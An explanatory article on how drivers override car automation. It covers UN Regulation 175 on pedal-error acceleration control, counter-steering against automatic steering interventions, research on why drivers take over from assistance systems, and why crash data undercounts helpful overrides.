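### Limiting the wrong pedal

UN Regulation 175 is the main exception to the principle that the accelerator takes priority. It covers drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake, usually while parking or setting off. Japan proposed the regulation, and UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers there are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal. It also cites British crash data in which seven out of eight such errors involved automatic cars. Manual cars also have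 a clutch, which many panicking drivers will presumably press, disconnecting the engine.

The regulation came into force on 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations, but this alone doesn't oblige any country to require the system. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175 関係）* (2025) ("On acceleration control for pedal error"), a summary by Japan's transport ministry, describes the test in the amended version. A vehicle, wall or pedestrian stands 1 or 1.5 metres from the car, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it meets one of the conditions for its starting state:

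- **From a standstill:** The car doesn't hit the obstacle, or hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without an obstacle.
- **While creeping forward:** The car doesn't hit the obstacle, or has stopped accelerating by the time it does.

Which of the two speed limits is stricter depends on how quickly the car accelerates. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would reach 10.8 km/h after 1.5 metres. The 30% rule lowers that to 7.6 km/h, which is already below the 8 km/h limit. A powerful electric car that accelerates twice as fast would reach 15.3 km/h over the same distance, and a 30% reduction would leave it at 10.7 km/h. Slowing it to 8 km/h instead removes nearly three-quarters of its energy at impact.

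The car has good evidence of a mistake in these tests, because almost nobody wants to accelerate fully into a wall a metre away. The driver in 稲垣's car park example makes the same kind of slip. But sensor readings are much the same when a car is stuck on a level crossing with a barrier down in front of it, and there the driver should break through the barrier.

The pedal is already on the floor, so the driver can't press harder to show that they mean it and needs another way to override the car. MLIT's requirements for cancelling the function include a display while it is off and conditions for it to come back on. A driver on a level crossing with a train coming might not find a switch in time, but the regulation doesn't require the car to stop completely. A design that lets the car push forward at a few kilometres per hour would pass and would probably get it off the crossing. The tests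 also don't cover a gentle press, so a manufacturer can let drivers edge up to a wall when parking.

Japan has written the amended requirements into its national rules, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* ("Overview of the international standard on acceleration control for pedal error"). The requirements will apply to new models from September 2030 and to all newly built cars in the affected classes from September 2032. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists 2026 documents for a matching global regulation, including a scenario for a simulator experiment and tests by Canada's transport department.

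None of this would have helped in Katy, because the tests in Regulation 175 use a stationary or creeping car with an obstacle right in front of it, and the Tesla accelerated along an open street. Extending the rule to higher speeds would be harder, because a full press on the accelerator is normal when overtaking. The car would need more evidence of a mistake, such as a map showing that the road ends in 100 metres.

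### Drivers who fight the wheel

Drivers can also override a car without meaning to. When a steering wheel suddenly turns in their hands, many people stiffen their arms or turn it back, a reflex called counter-steering. Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, tested 40 people in a simulator in which the car steered by itself just before a collision. The first time this happened, most held the wheel firmly or steered against the car, and most didn't realise that the car had intervened. After they were told to hold the wheel loosely, significantly more of them did so on a second drive.

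Knowing what to expect therefore helps, but drivers on the road would have to recall the instruction within one second, months or years after receiving it. Alternatively, the car can disconnect the steering wheel from the front wheels during the manoeuvre, so that the driver's reflex has no effect. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, this prevented every collision when the car steered correctly, but it left drivers unable to correct a false swerve.

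Disconnecting the wheel completely would also conflict with Regulation 79, which requires that drivers can always override steering assistance. A manufacturer could try to satisfy both aims with a strong motor that the driver can still overpower. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, the 50-newton limit corresponds to a torque of 9.5 newton metres. The stronger of the two motor settings in Bhardwaj's experiment reaches this torque when driver and car disagree by about 29 degrees, and the weaker at about 91 degrees.

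Drivers in that experiment found the stronger setting hard to overpower in time, so most people might be strong enough to override a system close to the legal limit but unable to do it quickly enough. The limit suits gentle lane keeping much better than a sudden swerve.

Lane keeping is safer partly because the rules limit how sharply it can steer. Regulation 171 normally limits the car's sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, and the rate at which it builds up to 5 metres per second squared each second. A car that steered the wrong way at these limits would move about 0.8 metres sideways in the first second. That is roughly the space between a car and the edge of its lane, so even with lane keeping the driver has only about a second to respond.

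The car could also ignore the driver's steering for the first half-second and obey it only if it continues. A reflex might be over by then, whereas a driver who has seen a real danger would probably keep turning. At the limits for lane keeping, a wrong steering movement by the car would shift it only about 10 cm during the delay. In an emergency swerve at 5 metres per second squared, it would shift the car about 60 cm and leave it moving sideways at 9 km/h. The delay therefore adds the least risk when the car steers gently, which is also when drivers are least likely to steer against it.

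### Hard and soft protection in later experiments

Itoh and Inagaki's simulator study, *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions during a lane change* (2014), found that hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering, was more effective at avoiding collisions than soft protection, which only stiffens the wheel. Alzamili later found more rear-end crashes with steering that drivers couldn't override, but the two findings are compatible because Alzamili's drivers were trying to avoid a different collision.

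A car could take both results into account by checking the road ahead before it blocks a lane change. If the lane ahead is clear, the driver has no obvious need to swerve, so a firm block is easier to justify. If a lorry has just braked ahead, the car should brake as hard as it can and let the driver steer. The check would miss some dangers, such as small debris that only the driver has seen, so even a firm block should probably give way to the driver eventually.

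### Why drivers step in

Crashes and simulated emergencies are a poor guide to ordinary overrides. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier road study of a Porsche system that controls the car's speed using maps and speed limits. Participants noted why they had intervened. Most interventions were unnecessary and unrelated to traffic. Drivers wanted a different speed in a bend, at a turn or where the limit changed. The same drivers intervened repeatedly at certain places on their commutes but not at other, similar places.

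In one recording, the speed limit fell twice and the driver pressed the accelerator four times, explaining afterwards that the car should have slowed down later and more smoothly. Each press overrode the system, which resumed slowing the car when the driver released the pedal. Pressing the brake would have switched the system off until the driver turned it back on. Regulation 171 now requires this same difference between the two pedals.

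Schwager and colleagues then tested a version that learned from these interventions. It treated each one as later and stronger than the driver wanted, so it moved the change of speed to an earlier point on the road and averaged it with the car's own plan. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of assistance systems, drivers were significantly more satisfied with this version and intervened significantly less often.

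Fewer unnecessary overrides could make the remaining ones easier to interpret, because a sudden press on a pedal would more often mean that something was wrong. But a car can't always safely learn a driver's preferences. The original system slows down just enough to reach a speed limit sign at the new limit, so a car that learned to slow down later would pass the sign above that limit, even without an override.

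Some interventions respond to real danger. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases from their collection of takeovers, which they had selected for small safety margins, unusual movements or strong responses by the driver. That is about 5% of the 16,446 clips. These were the main situations involving a vehicle ahead, some of which overlap:

| Situation | Cases | Share of the 749 |
|---|---|---|
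| The car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43% |
| The vehicle visible ahead was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data (a subset of the first row) | 97 | 13% |
| Another vehicle suddenly cut in | 82 | 11% |

In the rapid-closing cases, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of the takeovers, and drivers braked at more than 5 metres per second squared in 17%. In one example, a manufacturer's system barely slowed the car for most of the approach before the driver braked sharply. Under two standard models of how drivers follow other cars, braking would have started earlier.

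The 97 cases in the second row are the best candidates for overrides that corrected a failure of the car's sensing. They don't prove such a failure, because the recordings can't show whether the fault lay in a sensor, in the software or in how the data reached the recorder. They also don't show that the car would have crashed without the override, because it might have braked a moment later or emergency braking might have activated.

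Wang and Zhou also compared how the car approached the vehicle ahead over the previous second with how a typical driver would have approached it. They measured closing speed divided by distance. For each 0.01 per second by which the car exceeded the typical driver's value, the odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. At 50 metres, a difference of 0.01 per second means closing half a metre per second faster.

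So drivers seem to step in partly because the car brakes later than they would. They may recognise danger sooner than the car does, or simply prefer a larger safety margin. The measure only slightly improved predictions of when the system would disengage, so drivers have other reasons too.

### Why crash files undercount helpful overrides

An override that causes a crash can leave a police report, an insurance claim, an investigation and data showing exactly how far the driver pressed the pedal, while one that prevents a crash normally leaves no report, claim or investigation. Suppose drivers override their cars 10,000 times, preventing 90 crashes, causing 10 and making no difference to safety the other 9,900 times. The crash files will contain the 10 harmful overrides and none of the 90 helpful ones, even though overrides prevented nine times as many crashes as they caused.

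Counting crashes where the driver failed to override doesn't correct this. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes show what can happen when a driver doesn't step in, but not how often other drivers stepped in soon enough. Official definitions can reinforce the bias. Under Regulation 171, an event is a "safety-critical occurrence" only if it involves a collision in which somebody needs medical assistance or a safety device such as an airbag deploys. If a driver brakes just in time to avoid a stationary lorry, the event doesn't meet this definition, however badly the car performed.

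The files also omit drivers who override a correct manoeuvre but don't crash, so some harmful overrides go uncounted. The recordings that Wang and Zhou used do include interventions without crashes. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded data while the manufacturer's own system drove, which makes the results more relevant to ordinary cars, though the drivers may not be typical.

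Automated lane keeping systems could provide better data, because Regulation 157 requires them to keep a record whether or not there is a crash. They must store each override that switches the system off, each takeover request that a pedal press triggers, and each driver input that the car reduces or suppresses. The times need to be accurate only to within a second, but the record must keep events with the same time in order, so an investigator could see whether the driver braked before or after the car began an emergency manoeuvre. The record doesn't have to include what the driver had seen or what the car would have done next.

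Manufacturers could estimate how many crashes overrides prevent by simulating what the car's software would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. If the simulated car crashes, the override probably prevented a crash, but if it stops in time, the driver may just have been cautious. The simulation would have to include emergency braking, or it would count crashes that the car was about to prevent as ones the driver prevented. It would also miss any obstacle that the car's sensors had failed to record, so manufacturers would need to check a sample of the results against video.
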